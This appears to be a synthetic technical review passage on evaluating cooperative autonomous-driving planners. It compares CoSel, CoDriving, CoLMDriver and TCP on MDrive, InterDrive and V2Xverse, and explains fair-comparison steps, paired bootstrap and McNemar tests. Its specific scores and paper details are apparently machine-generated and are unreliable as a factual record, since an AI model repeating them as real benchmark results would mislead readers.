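The mean in the last column weights each part equally, although the Interaction part has more than twice as many scenarios as InterDrive. With this weighting, CoLMDriver leads TCP by 77.2 to 76.8, but if every scenario counts equally, TCP leads by 76.0 to 74.6.

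### Shared perception doesn't always improve planning

Coscoy and colleagues found that systems with several cooperating vehicles generally do better than single-vehicle ones, and that sharing sensor information improves perception but doesn't always improve planning.

In every part of the suite, CoDriving scores higher than all four single-vehicle systems that Coscoy and colleagues tested. But CoSel's planner, which uses only one car's sensors, has a mean driving score of 82.2, almost the same as CoDriving's 82.7, and its success rate on InterDrive is 13 percentage points higher. A better planner can therefore make up for most of the benefit of shared perception.

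V2Xverse-85, the suite in which a roadside unit helps one car, gives a closer comparison because its results include CoDriving with different kinds of sharing. *CoSel* reports one run of each system on the same 85 route-scenario combinations.

| System | What it receives from the roadside unit | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| CoDriving, no fusion | Nothing | 55.8 |
| CoDriving, early fusion | Raw sensor data | 56.7 |
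| CoDriving | Features | 59.1 |
| CoDriving, late fusion | Detected objects | 63.2 |
| F-Cooper | Features | 50.8 |
| V2X-ViT | Features | 52.0 |
| TCP | Nothing | 66.7 |

Two of the systems that receive shared features score lower than CoDriving does when it receives no shared data, and TCP, which also receives none, scores highest. However, TCP's caution left it blocked or out of time on 41 of the 85 runs. Most of the differences between the CoDriving versions are too small to confirm with one run each.

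One explanation is that the systems have almost no examples to learn from. They imitate an expert driver, so they can learn to use a roadside warning only from moments when the expert brakes for something the car can't see. In V2Xverse's training data, the car's own sensors could see 97.7% of the 7,158 road users and objects that made the expert brake. The expert never braked for a road user ahead that only the roadside unit could see.

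Planning paths close to the expert's doesn't guarantee a high driving score either. In *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, a cooperative system called UniMM-V2X had the smallest average distance from the expert's path, 1.03 metres, but a driving score of only 49.3. AURORA, which uses a vision-language model to reason about the scene before planning, scored 76.0.

Shared perception can help when the planner uses it directly. *CooperDrive* (2026) reports tests in which real vehicles exchanged lists of detected objects and fed them into a conventional planner. The cars anticipated hazards earlier, without changes to the planner's design. A conventional planner already has rules for responding to objects in its path, so it doesn't have to learn from examples how to respond to a shared detection.

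### Negotiation in dense traffic

Coscoy and colleagues also find that negotiation improves planning but harms it in complex, dense traffic. CoLMDriver's scores fit this pattern. On InterDrive, it scores 85.3, compared with 83.6 for TCP. In the Interaction part, which has roundabouts, work zones and reactive background traffic, CoLMDriver drops to 67.9, while TCP drops only to 75.8. CoDriving, which shares perception but doesn't negotiate, scores 79.1 there.

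CoLMDriver performs about as well when fixed rules replace its language negotiation. The rule-based version has a driving score of 66.7 and a success rate of 53.7%, against 67.9 and 51.9% for the negotiating version. This suggests that the negotiation itself is not the main cause of the drop. Both versions use the same perception and path planning, so the weakness may lie there, or in setting an order among the connected cars that the surrounding traffic doesn't follow.

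A negotiated agreement can fail in more ways when there is background traffic. Suppose car A agrees to slow down so that car B can enter a roundabout, but a car outside the agreement takes the gap. B has to stop, and both have to negotiate again. The drop at InterDrive's crossings after background traffic was added fits this explanation, and it affected the rule-based variant too.

### CoSel: choosing among a planner's own paths

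*CoSel* gives the planner only its own car's camera images, with no shared information. The planner proposes many candidate trajectories, each combining a path with a speed profile. A separate network uses detections from all sources to predict where other road users may go, and a selector then checks the candidates against these predictions.

For each road user i, the network estimates the probability e_i that it exists and six possible futures with probabilities w_im. Let s_c(i, m) be 1 if candidate c avoids a collision in future m, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the candidate is safe is

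P(c) = Π_i [ (1 − e_i) + e_i · Σ_m w_im · s_c(i, m) ]

The selector accepts a candidate path if P(c) is at least 0.7. Suppose a roadside unit reports a car behind a truck. The network estimates a 90% chance that the car exists and, if it exists, a 60% chance that it will cross the planner's preferred path at a time that causes a collision. For that path, P(c) is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.46, so the selector rejects it. If driving the same path more slowly reduces the chance of a collision with the car, if it exists, to 10%, P(c) rises to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.91 and the selector accepts it.

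If the planner's choice passes, the car normally follows it unchanged. Otherwise the selector first looks for another speed on the same path, then for another path. If no candidate passes, it looks for one from which the car could still brake safely. The threshold can be as low as 0.7 because the predictions cover the next four seconds and the selector repeats the check every 0.2 seconds, so it can still reject a plan as the danger becomes clearer.

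The network can learn from every road user in every recorded scene because the recording shows where each one went. This avoids CoDriving's shortage of examples. To simulate hidden road users in training scenes, the developers deleted the car's own detection of them and kept the detection from another source.

The system with the highest mean score on MDrive settles conflicts between connected cars with a simple rule, close to first-come-first-served, without negotiation. The car expected to arrive first has priority, and the others treat the place where the paths meet as an obstacle until that car has passed. If the car with priority can't move for a set time, the order changes, which prevents some deadlocks.

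CoSel has a mean driving score of 85.8, compared with 82.7 for CoDriving. Most of this lead comes from the selector, since CoSel's planner alone scores 82.2. In the Interaction part, CoSel also has the higher driving score, but CoDriving succeeds more often (70.5% of runs against 68.2%). CoSel must therefore lose fewer points in its failed runs. If successful runs score about 100, CoSel's failed runs average about 39 points and CoDriving's about 29.

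Only part of the selector's benefit comes from cooperation. On V2Xverse-85, the planner alone scores 57.6. Checking its candidates against the car's own detections raises the score to 62.9, and adding the roadside unit's detections raises it to 70.7. The 95% confidence interval for this last gain is 0.3 to 15.5 points, so the benefit of sharing is probably real but could be small.

Collisions give more direct evidence. On InterDrive, 21 of the 175 connected cars hit another vehicle when they exchanged no messages, and 8 did when they exchanged them. In the Interaction part, 5.7 in every 100 cars hit a stationary object such as a cone or barrier when the planner drove alone, compared with 0.9 with CoSel, which also receives roadside lidar data. The object detectors had not been trained to recognise such things, but the roadside lidar registered that something was there.

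In one version of the stress test described earlier, the tested car's sensors can't detect any pedestrians, so it depends on the roadside unit. The number of scenarios with a collision, out of 72, rose from 17 to 19 for CoSel and from 19 to 32 for CoDriving. CoDriving still received the roadside features but made much less use of them.

In all these tests, every message arrives on time and intact. A late or missing message would affect the priority rule most, because two cars with different information could each determine that it goes first.

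### The 2026 MDrive challenge

Coscoy and colleagues also opened MDrive to other teams, with submissions due by 1 May 2026. The challenge was meant to test whether systems that use messages from other vehicles and roadside units can succeed more often than the best single-vehicle systems. The DriveX Workshop, a meeting on cooperative driving, offered prizes of $300 and scheduled the winners' presentation for June. It listed MDrive as a challenge again at a later edition that year.

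The organisers expected cooperation to help most where vehicles can't see one another and in dense merges. CoSel's results with hidden pedestrians support the expectation about visibility. The benefit in dense merges is less certain, because CoLMDriver does well in InterDrive's merges but loses much of its advantage in the denser traffic of the Interaction part. That part mixes merges with nine other kinds of situation, so scoring its ten on-ramp scenarios separately would test this better.

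## Making the comparison fair

CoLMDriver leads CoDriving by 14.4 points on InterDrive in one published table and by 1.3 points on the same 46 scenarios in another. A fair comparison changes only the planner, so that a difference in scores can't come from anything else. This takes eight steps, each of which prevents a particular mistake:

1. **Give every planner the same information.** Otherwise better data can pass for better planning.
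2. **Use the same vehicle model and controller.** Otherwise a planner can lose points for bad steering that has nothing to do with its plans.
3. **Allow the same computing time on the same computer.** Otherwise a slow planner gets extra time for free.
4. **Spend the same effort on tuning.** Otherwise a carefully adjusted new planner competes with old ones that nobody has adjusted.
5. **Run every planner oneself, on the same scenarios and random seeds.** Otherwise differences in simulator, traffic or scoring end up in the results.
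6. **Report each scenario.** Otherwise large gains and losses can cancel out in the average.
7. **Test the paired differences.** Otherwise a lucky run can look like a better planner.
8. **Publish failures and exclusions.** Otherwise a planner can gain points because its worst runs are missing.

### Equal conditions for every planner

Cooperative planners receive more data than single-vehicle planners. Researchers can separate the value of the data from the quality of the planning by running each cooperative planner again without its messages. On V2Xverse-85, CoSel leads CoDriving by 11.6 points. With only the car's own detections, it still leads by 3.8 points, so about a third of its lead doesn't depend on shared data.

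The controller that carries out a planned path can matter as much as the planner. In one test, *CoSel* added its selector to CoDriving and the score rose from 59.1 to 65.6, but the combination also used CoSel's controller. With that controller and no selector, CoDriving scored only 39.4 on the 77 routes it finished. The gain is therefore 6.5 points over the original CoDriving, and about 26 over CoDriving with the new controller. The second comparison is fairer because only the selector changes, but part of the 26-point gain may come from the selector making up for a controller that doesn't suit CoDriving.

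CommonRoad's *Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles 2024* set the same car, vehicle model and cost function for every entry in advance. In an optional practice phase, teams uploaded finished paths, which don't show how long the planner took or whether someone adjusted its settings for that one scenario. In the scored phase, teams submitted the planner itself as a Docker image, a package with everything a program needs to run, and CommonRoad ran it on its own server. The MDrive challenge of Coscoy and colleagues also collects code and trained weights, and its server connects every entry to the same build of CARLA.

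If a suite measures computing time, each planner should run on a computer that is doing nothing else. Coscoy and colleagues recommend running scenarios in parallel on shared graphics processors when there are more than about ten. This is harmless if the simulator waits for the planner. If the traffic keeps moving while the planner computes, other runs could slow the planner down and make it drive worse.

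Equal tuning is the hardest condition to meet. CoSel's developers used 53 validation scenarios, set in towns that the test doesn't use, to choose its risk budget of 0.3, which corresponds to the 0.7 safety threshold described earlier. In a replay of these scenarios, 7.25% of decisions were unsafe with a budget of 0.1 and 7.95% with a budget of 0.5, but the lower budget caused more than three times as many warnings where there was no conflict. The competing systems ran with their released weights, so nobody made a similar choice for them.

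Researchers commonly compare a new planner with competitors they have not retrained, since retraining every competitor takes a lot of work. But automatic tuning alone raised the mean success rate of Kurzer's tree search by 45 percentage points at short search lengths, far more than most reported leads between planners. A remedy that takes less work is to give each planner the same number of trial runs on the same validation scenarios and to publish the settings tried.

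### One suite, two sets of scores

The table compares the InterDrive driving scores in the CoLMDriver paper by Liu and colleagues with those for MDrive's InterDrive part. The last column gives the CoLMDriver paper's infraction score, and a low score means many collisions.

| System | CoLMDriver paper | MDrive | Change | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 25.4 | 57.5 | +32.1 | 0.33 |
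| UniAD | 35.2 | 57.5 | +22.3 | 0.38 |
| CoDriving | 74.1 | 84.0 | +9.9 | 0.76 |
| Rule-based | 78.4 | 83.8 | +5.4 | 0.80 |
| TCP | 73.7 | 83.6 | +9.9 | 0.82 |
| LMDrive | 48.8 | 56.7 | +7.9 | 0.85 |
| CoLMDriver | 88.5 | 85.3 | −3.2 | 0.90 |

Six of the seven systems score higher on MDrive, and the two with the most collisions gain by far the most.

A different choice of scenarios is an unlikely cause, because MDrive includes all 46. Background traffic is also an unlikely cause. The scores in the CoLMDriver paper's main table come from runs without other traffic, and adding traffic lowered the success rates of TCP, CoDriving and CoLMDriver. If MDrive had added traffic, most scores should have fallen.

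Liu and colleagues used CARLA 0.9.10.1, while Coscoy and colleagues use version 0.9.12 with their own fixes. The version can affect how cars respond to the controls or what the cameras show. The trained weights may also differ. MDrive runs UniAD with weights trained for Bench2Drive, and if Liu and colleagues used others, the two UniAD rows report results for different trained models.

Scoring is the most likely cause of the pattern. In InterDrive, all the vehicles under test share one infraction score per task, and a task succeeds only with a full driving score. MDrive's success rates don't fit this rule. If each of its 46 scenarios counts as one success or one failure, CoDriving's 66.1% can't come from a single run of all or some of them. It could be an average over several runs, or the result of counting success separately for each vehicle.

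Suppose two of four cars collide, all four finish, and the penalty is a factor of 0.6 for each car involved in a collision. With a shared infraction score, the run scores 100 · 0.6² = 36 and fails. If each car has its own score, the cars get 60, 60, 100 and 100, which averages 80, and half of them succeed. A run without collisions scores 100 either way. Scoring each car separately would therefore help systems that collide often and make little difference to the others, which roughly matches the table.

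This isn't proof, because low scores also have more room to rise on any easier test. Anyone with the recorded runs could check it by scoring them under both rules. If a difference remained, the next step would be to run the same weights in both versions of CARLA.

### Rechecking InterDrive's totals

As noted earlier, CoLMDriver's total of 88.5 doesn't match its group results, although weighting the groups by their 18, 20 and 8 routes reproduces the totals of the other six systems. This calculation doesn't appear in the CoLMDriver paper and uses only the results printed there. For TCP, it gives (18 · 77.64 + 20 · 82.18 + 8 · 43.52) / 46 = 73.68, exactly the published total. For CoLMDriver, none of the four measures matches:

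| CoLMDriver | Published total | Total from the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 88.53 | 85.14 |
| Route completion | 94.05% | 92.54% |
| Infraction score | 0.903 | 0.866 |
| Success rate | 80.4% | 76.9% |

One misprinted number can't explain four mismatches. An error only in the merging group can't explain the driving score either, because that group would have to score 106 out of 100.

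CoLMDriver's success rates suggest that its total may come from one good run, while at least one of its group results, the merging rate, is an average over several runs. The published total of 80.4% matches 37 successes in 46 routes. The paper's tests of CoLMDriver's components list the same total, and their other rates also match whole numbers of routes out of 46. But the merging rate is 92%, and the closest rates a single run of 20 routes can give are 90% and 95%. An average over three runs could give it, since 55 successes out of 60 is 91.7%.

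The paper's description of the experiments mentions no such difference. The runs with background traffic, reported in the appendix, don't account for the missing points either. CoLMDriver succeeded on only 63% of routes in those runs, so including them would lower the total.

With a total of 85.1, CoLMDriver still comes first, but its lead over CoDriving is 11.0 points instead of 14.4. CoLMDriver's score is then almost the same in both publications (85.1 and 85.3), so nearly all of the fall in its lead from 11.0 points to 1.3 comes from CoDriving's higher score on MDrive. CoLMDriver's two scores could be close by coincidence if the two suites use different scoring methods.

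### Testing paired differences

Scenarios differ much more in difficulty than good planners differ in skill. Suppose planner A scores 95 in an easy scenario and 25 in a hard one, and planner B scores 90 and 20. Each planner's scores vary by 70 points, but A leads by 5 both times. A paired test uses the difference between the planners in each scenario, which removes the variation in difficulty. It needs a result for each planner in each scenario, which is one reason to publish those results as well as averages.

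Per-scenario results also show how often a planner does worse than the baseline, which an average improvement would hide. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares solver settings for a planner that breaks the least important rules first when it can't obey them all. One setting did better than the baseline setting in 23% of cases, equally well in 69% and worse in nearly 8%.

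The paired bootstrap estimates how much an average lead owes to the particular scenarios in the suite. Suppose A beats B by 40 points in three of ten scenarios, loses by 40 in one and ties in six, for an average lead of 8. The procedure is:

1. Write down the ten differences: 40, 40, 40, −40 and six zeros.
2. Draw ten of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and average them. Some scenarios will appear twice or more, others not at all.
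3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the averages. The rest form the 95% interval.

Here the interval runs from −8 to 24. It includes zero, so ten scenarios aren't enough to show that A is better.

McNemar's test serves the same purpose for results that are either success or failure. It ignores scenarios in which both planners succeed or both fail, because these don't show which planner is better. If the planners are equally good, each remaining scenario is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that such tosses would split at least as unevenly as the actual results. In each row of the next table, A succeeds in five more scenarios than B.

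| Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.42 |

When two planners run the same scenarios, a given lead in successes is weaker evidence the more scenarios there are in which only one planner succeeds. Even if it is the same planner every time, it takes six such scenarios to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. On InterDrive, CoLMDriver's published total corresponds to 37 successes and that of its rule-based variant to 33. In the best case for CoLMDriver, it succeeded in every scenario the variant did and in four more, which gives a p-value of 0.125. However the successes were distributed, these results cannot show at the 0.05 threshold that negotiation in language works better than the rules.

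*CoSel* uses both tests on V2Xverse-85. The car ended blocked or out of time on 28 routes without the roadside unit's detections and on 18 with them (p = 0.031). With these totals, that p-value is possible only if the detections prevented this outcome on 14 routes and caused it on 4 others.

CoSel leads CoDriving by 11.6 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 19.6, so the lead is very probably real but its size is uncertain. With 85 routes, the interval extends about 8 points to either side, and halving that margin would take four times as many routes. If the difference between two planners varies as much from route to route as it does here, confirming a 3-point lead would take about 600 routes, and a 1.3-point lead about 3,200.

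On InterDrive's 46 scenarios, the same variability would give an interval of about plus or minus 11 points. CoLMDriver's 1.3-point lead over CoDriving on MDrive would then be consistent with anything from a 10-point deficit to a 12-point lead. Leads of one to three points on suites of this size are therefore too small to establish a ranking.

CoSel's 3.1-point lead over CoDriving on MDrive is also uncertain, because with 225 scenarios the interval would extend about 5 points on either side. *CoSel* gives no interval for this lead because it copied the competitors' MDrive scores from the published results and had no per-scenario results to pair with its own.

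An average score can also hide a clear difference in behaviour. On V2Xverse-85, CoSel scores only 4 points more than TCP, and *CoSel* gives no interval for that lead. But TCP ended blocked or out of time on 41 routes, compared with 18 for CoSel (p < 0.001). TCP, however, collided less with pedestrians and fixed objects.

These tests assume that scenarios are independent, but the 85 cases in V2Xverse-85 use only 58 different routes, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger. They also don't measure how much a learned planner would change if its developers retrained it. Comparing seven systems involves 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

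### Costs on scenarios that both planners solve

A collision or deadlock can count as zero points, but when a planner finds no valid path, there is no travel time or comfort cost to measure. This makes it hard to compare planners' costs in the CommonRoad competitions.

Researchers rarely test different planners on the same scenarios, so Kochdumper, Wang and colleagues organised a large comparison, reported in *Results of the 2023 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The scenarios cover motorways and towns with several kinds of road users. *CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition 2024* (2025) reports on the next competition. In its example scenario, the planner has to bring one car through other traffic to a goal region. These are single-vehicle problems, but cost functions in a cooperative suite raise the same difficulty.

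An invented example with three planners shows what can happen. A lower cost is better.

| Scenario | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Roundabout | 20 | 24 | Fails |
| Narrow passage | 30 | Fails | Fails |

If each planner's average covers only the scenarios it solved, C ranks first with 12, followed by B with 16 and A with 20. C solves the fewest scenarios but ranks first because its average includes none of the hard ones.

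Researchers can avoid this by comparing only scenarios that both planners solve. A then beats B by 15 to 16. But if researchers add C, the motorway is the only scenario that all three solve, and there B beats A by 8 to 10. Adding a weak third planner therefore reverses the order of A and B, even though both drive as before. The narrow passage, which only A can solve, counts in neither comparison.

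The set of scenarios that every planner solves shrinks quickly as planners are added. If ten planners each solve 80% of the scenarios and fail independently, that set contains only about 11% of the scenarios. Those will mostly be easy ones, where the planners differ least.

An alternative is to give each failure a fixed cost. With a cost of 50 per failure, A averages 20, B about 27 and C about 37. With a cost of 20, B and C both average about 17 and beat A, so a planner scores better by failing in the narrow passage than by driving through it. A failure must therefore cost more than any solution a planner is likely to find.

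Another way to compare planners is to rank them first by how many scenarios they solve. The 2021 call for CommonRoad's *Competition for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the number of solved scenarios alongside efficiency, safety and compliance with traffic rules. If that number always decides first, solving one more scenario outweighs any reduction in cost, even in a suite of hundreds. Publishing three figures for each pair of planners is safer: how many scenarios each solves, how many both solve, and the cost difference on the scenarios both solve.

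### Failures and exclusions

Missing runs have a similar effect. CoDriving with CoSel's controller finished 77 of 85 routes and averaged 39.4 on them. The eight missing routes could have scored anything from 0 to 100, so the average over all 85 lies between 35.7 and 45.1. Even the upper limit is well below the original CoDriving's 59.1, so the missing routes can't change which version scored higher. A suite's author can calculate these limits whenever runs are missing. If the ranking changes between them, the comparison is undecided.

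Researchers should also apply the same exclusion rule to every planner. On V2Xverse-85, CoSel was involved in 31 collisions with other road users. In 19 of them, it was standing still or the other road user hit it from behind. In one scenario type, a pedestrian starts behind the car, runs along the lane and reaches any car that slows down. Leaving such collisions out would be reasonable if it were done for every planner, but *CoSel* can identify them only in its own runs because the logs of the competing systems don't record where the other road users were. *CoSel* keeps these collisions in the scores. Removing them from CoSel's results alone would give it an unfair advantage over its competitors.

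Small inconsistencies can reveal missing data. *CoSel* reports its driving score on the InterDrive part of MDrive as 89.6 in one table and 90.3 in another. The infraction rates listed with the 90.3 are consistent with a total of 156 vehicles, but the text gives 175. The two scores may come from different runs or different selections of vehicles, and a published list of runs would show which. The 0.7-point difference is half of CoLMDriver's lead over CoDriving on the same scenarios.

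A fair comparison also accounts for unsuccessful attempts. If a team tries ten versions of a planner on the test suite and reports only the best, part of that version's lead is luck. *CoSel* describes earlier designs that didn't work. One fed the roadside unit's data straight into the planner and scored 6.7 points lower than the same planner without the data, although the two versions also differed in training. Another reordered the planner's final candidate paths and would have prevented only 1 of 19 collisions with pedestrians. From these results, readers can see how many ideas the team tried, and other teams can avoid repeating them.

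A comparison can also leave out whole kinds of planner. Liu and colleagues didn't test CoLMDriver against cooperative planners based on mathematical optimisation, because the code wasn't public or ran on another platform, so its first place on InterDrive doesn't show that it beats them. These planners may do well on InterDrive, since its conflicts involve few cars, which can exchange their planned paths.

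### Scores from different suites

A planner that scores 80 on one suite isn't necessarily better than a planner that scores 60 on another, even if both scores run from 0 to 100, because the suites may measure different things. Alban and colleagues point out that CARLA's benchmark counts route progress and infractions, CommonRoad's assesses driving style and rule violations, and Waymo's simulation benchmark rewards movements that resemble human driving.

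Two suites with the same scoring formula can produce different scores for the same driving. If a car hits one vehicle per kilometre and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6, it scores 60 on a 1-kilometre route and 21.6 on a 3-kilometre route. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) therefore reports short traffic scenarios separately from long routes, where errors accumulate. It gives route completion and infractions alongside the driving score.

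Even the ranking of planners can change from one benchmark to another. On Bench2Drive's public leaderboard, VAD scores 42.4, while UniAD-Tiny and TCP both score 40.7. On InterDrive, TCP scores 73.7, UniAD 35.2 and VAD 25.4.

Averaging the two suites would give TCP 57.2 and VAD 33.9. All of TCP's lead comes from InterDrive, where it is ahead by 48 points, while VAD is ahead by less than 2 on Bench2Drive. In a plain average, the suite with the widest spread decides the ranking. If MDrive's scores for the same InterDrive scenarios replaced the earlier ones, TCP's average lead would shrink from 23 points to 12.

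Averaging ranks instead of scores ignores the size of each lead, so VAD's lead of less than 2 points would count as much as TCP's lead of 48. Rescaling each suite's scores to the same spread doesn't solve the problem either, because the spread depends on which planners took part. One very weak entry can make the differences among the others look small.

Results with the same scenario or planner name may also not be comparable. On InterDrive, TCP succeeds on 70% of merging routes. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), which compares end-to-end systems on Bench2Drive, gives TCP a merging score of 16%. InterDrive's merges have two to four cars that all run TCP, whereas Bench2Drive tests one car among background traffic. A planner's name can also refer to several versions. Bench2Drive's leaderboard includes UniAD-Tiny, while MDrive uses the base version of UniAD. A variant of TCP called TCP-ctrl scores 10 points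 less than TCP.

Results from several suites are still useful together if the same versions of the planners run on all of them. A planner that wins on every suite, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero each time, has stronger support than one that wins on a single suite. If the ranking changes between suites, as it does for TCP and VAD, the separate results are more informative than any average because they point to the situations where each planner does better.
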